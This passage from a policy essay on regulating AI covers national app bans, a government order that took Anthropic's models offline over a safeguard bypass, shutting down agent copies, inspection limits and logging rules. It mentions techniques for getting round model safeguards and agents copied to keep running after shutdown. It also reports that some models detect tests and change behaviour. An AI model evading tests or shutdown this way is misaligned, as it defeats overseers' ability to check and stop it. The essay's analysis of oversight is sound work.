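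South Korea got more concessions from DeepSeek. New downloads stopped there in February 2025, although Nover reported that the website remained accessible. The app returned on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). By then the privacy regulator had found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean, but accepted only some of the government's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

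In January 2026 three countries acted against Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, because people were using it to make sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia followed within a day and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, explains that the governments could move quickly because they already had powers and experience from blocking pornography and gambling sites.

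Malaysia's block lasted nearly two weeks, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Indonesia lifted its block at the start of February after X committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse. Indonesian officials said they would keep checking and could suspend Grok again, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). X made the commitment within a month, and most lawsuits take longer, but the commitment is not evidence that the images stopped.

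National blocks therefore seem to work better as leverage over companies than as a way to keep people from using a system. A company that wants its customers back has a reason to fix the fault, just as the owner of a detained ship does. That reason is much weaker for a company that claims not to be in the market, and determined users can get around the block in either case.

American states may test this next. On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Scribner (2026) notes in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that OpenAI could respond to some restrictions by changing the service only in Florida. That would work for age limits, but an order against developing a model would affect every state, because OpenAI can't develop a model everywhere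 except Florida.

### Switching off a hosted model

A stop order can take effect on a hosted model within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

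Anthropic restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks later. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The order probably achieved something persuasion had not, since *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

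The order was also blunt. The government was worried by a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including weaker models of its own and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Hundreds of millions of people lost a service, and if Anthropic is right, the capability that worried the government remained available elsewhere.

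A port inspector who detains a ship tells the crew what to fix, but Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. That request is reasonable even if this order was justified, because a developer can fix a fault faster when it knows what the fault is.

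### Why stopping one copy does not stop the others

Detaining a ship keeps it from sailing, but shutting down an agent may not keep it from running elsewhere. An agent consists of files and a running process, and its operator can save the files before anyone stops the process. In the freight example, the cloud host could switch off the server in the afternoon, and the fraudster could have the same agent running at another host by evening, with the same instructions and the same list of trucking companies.

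The more copies of an agent there are, the less likely the authorities are to stop them all. If they have a 90% chance of finding and stopping each of ten independent copies, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Any copy they miss can start ten more. The attack on Hugging Face likewise continued after many of OpenAI's agents had stopped running.

Targeting something that all the copies need usually works better. If they all run on one hosted model, the developer can stop them together, much as regulators grounded every 737 MAX at once. If they all use the same stolen credentials, the victim can cancel them. The freight agents all need the furniture maker's good name, so a warning to trucking companies would make every copy useless, even one on a computer that nobody has found. But the fraudster could switch to another company's name, so the warning would only delay the fraud.

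### What inspectors can miss in a model

Models and their safeguards change much faster than the equipment a ship inspector checks, such as lifeboats, so an inspection of them goes out of date sooner. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 blocked the reported technique, but it also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests. Even a careful assessment finished on launch day, 9 June, would have been out of date by 1 July.

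Testing can also miss a great deal, because nobody can try everything a user might type. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the suspension over a technique that Anthropic considers minor. The testing was still worthwhile, since nobody had found a method that defeated all the safeguards. But passing such tests is weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than passing a lifeboat drill is for a ship.

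Inspectors are also scarce. The EU's unit for models, for example, has 36 people. Inspectors could save effort by checking only significant changes, but someone has to decide which changes are significant, and the developer usually knows about them first. Even a thorough inspection might have passed the model the freight fraudster used, because booking a lorry is harmless unless it is done in another company's name.

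AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and may change their behaviour in response. Inspectors therefore need to see records of agents' ordinary work as well as test results.

### Checks that count in another country

AI has no equivalent of the minimum standards that let countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates. A large developer will have to register separately in New York and Illinois, and the EU's AI Office will recognize neither registration. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that oversight of computing providers will also need to become international to be effective. Otherwise the freight fraudster can rent his next server in a country that doesn't check customers.

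Agreeing on how to measure a fault would be a useful start. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scale would also apply to the companies drafting it, so governments would need to check it before relying on it. But a shared scale would at least let regulators in different countries understand each other's findings.

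### The case against detailed logs

Logs that help investigators also reveal a lot about the people who use agents. An agent that manages a person's affairs may read their email, bank statements and messages from their doctor, and a full log would include all of it. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring each use of a model directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs. Businesses have similar worries about trade secrets. Anthropic says its 30-day retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

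Storing logs also creates a security risk, because a thief who breaks in could get the private records of thousands of customers at once, perhaps along with passwords that would make further break-ins easier.

One reply is to record less. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. For important actions that an agent takes on its own initiative, the standard calls for a record of who approved the action, when, with what details and with what result. For the freight agent, one short entry per booking would be enough to prove the fraud without storing every email. It might not be enough to explain why an agent went wrong. METR's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, depended on the agents' full reasoning.

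Another reply is to keep logs only briefly. *Agentic process evidence* notes that the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Short retention limits what a thief can steal, but also what an investigator can find. If a provider deleted its records after 30 days and the furniture maker complained on day 45, the log of the first 600 bookings would be gone. A provider could reasonably delete the full text after a month and keep the short entries for a year or more.

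Sealed storage would protect logs while they exist. The provider would encrypt each entry, and a separate body would hold the key. Neither the provider's employees nor a thief who stole the logs could read them without the key. But the provider couldn't search the logs for misuse either, so it would have to run its automated checks before encrypting each entry. The separate body would also need to guard the key well, since anyone who stole both the key and the logs could read everything.

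Access could then depend on a court order, as searches of a home often do. The police would have to show a judge why they needed the log and which part of it. In the freight case this would be easy, because they would have a complaint, a booking reference and a date. The drawback is delay, especially if the provider is in another country. A judge or the police could first order the provider to stop deleting the relevant records, and the decision about reading them could wait.

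These safeguards make logging much easier to defend on hosted services, where the provider can apply them. Honest customers would still bear most of the loss of privacy, while a fraudster could run a model on his own computer without keeping a log. If the rules became too intrusive, some honest customers might also move to open-weight models, and investigators would lose records they have now.
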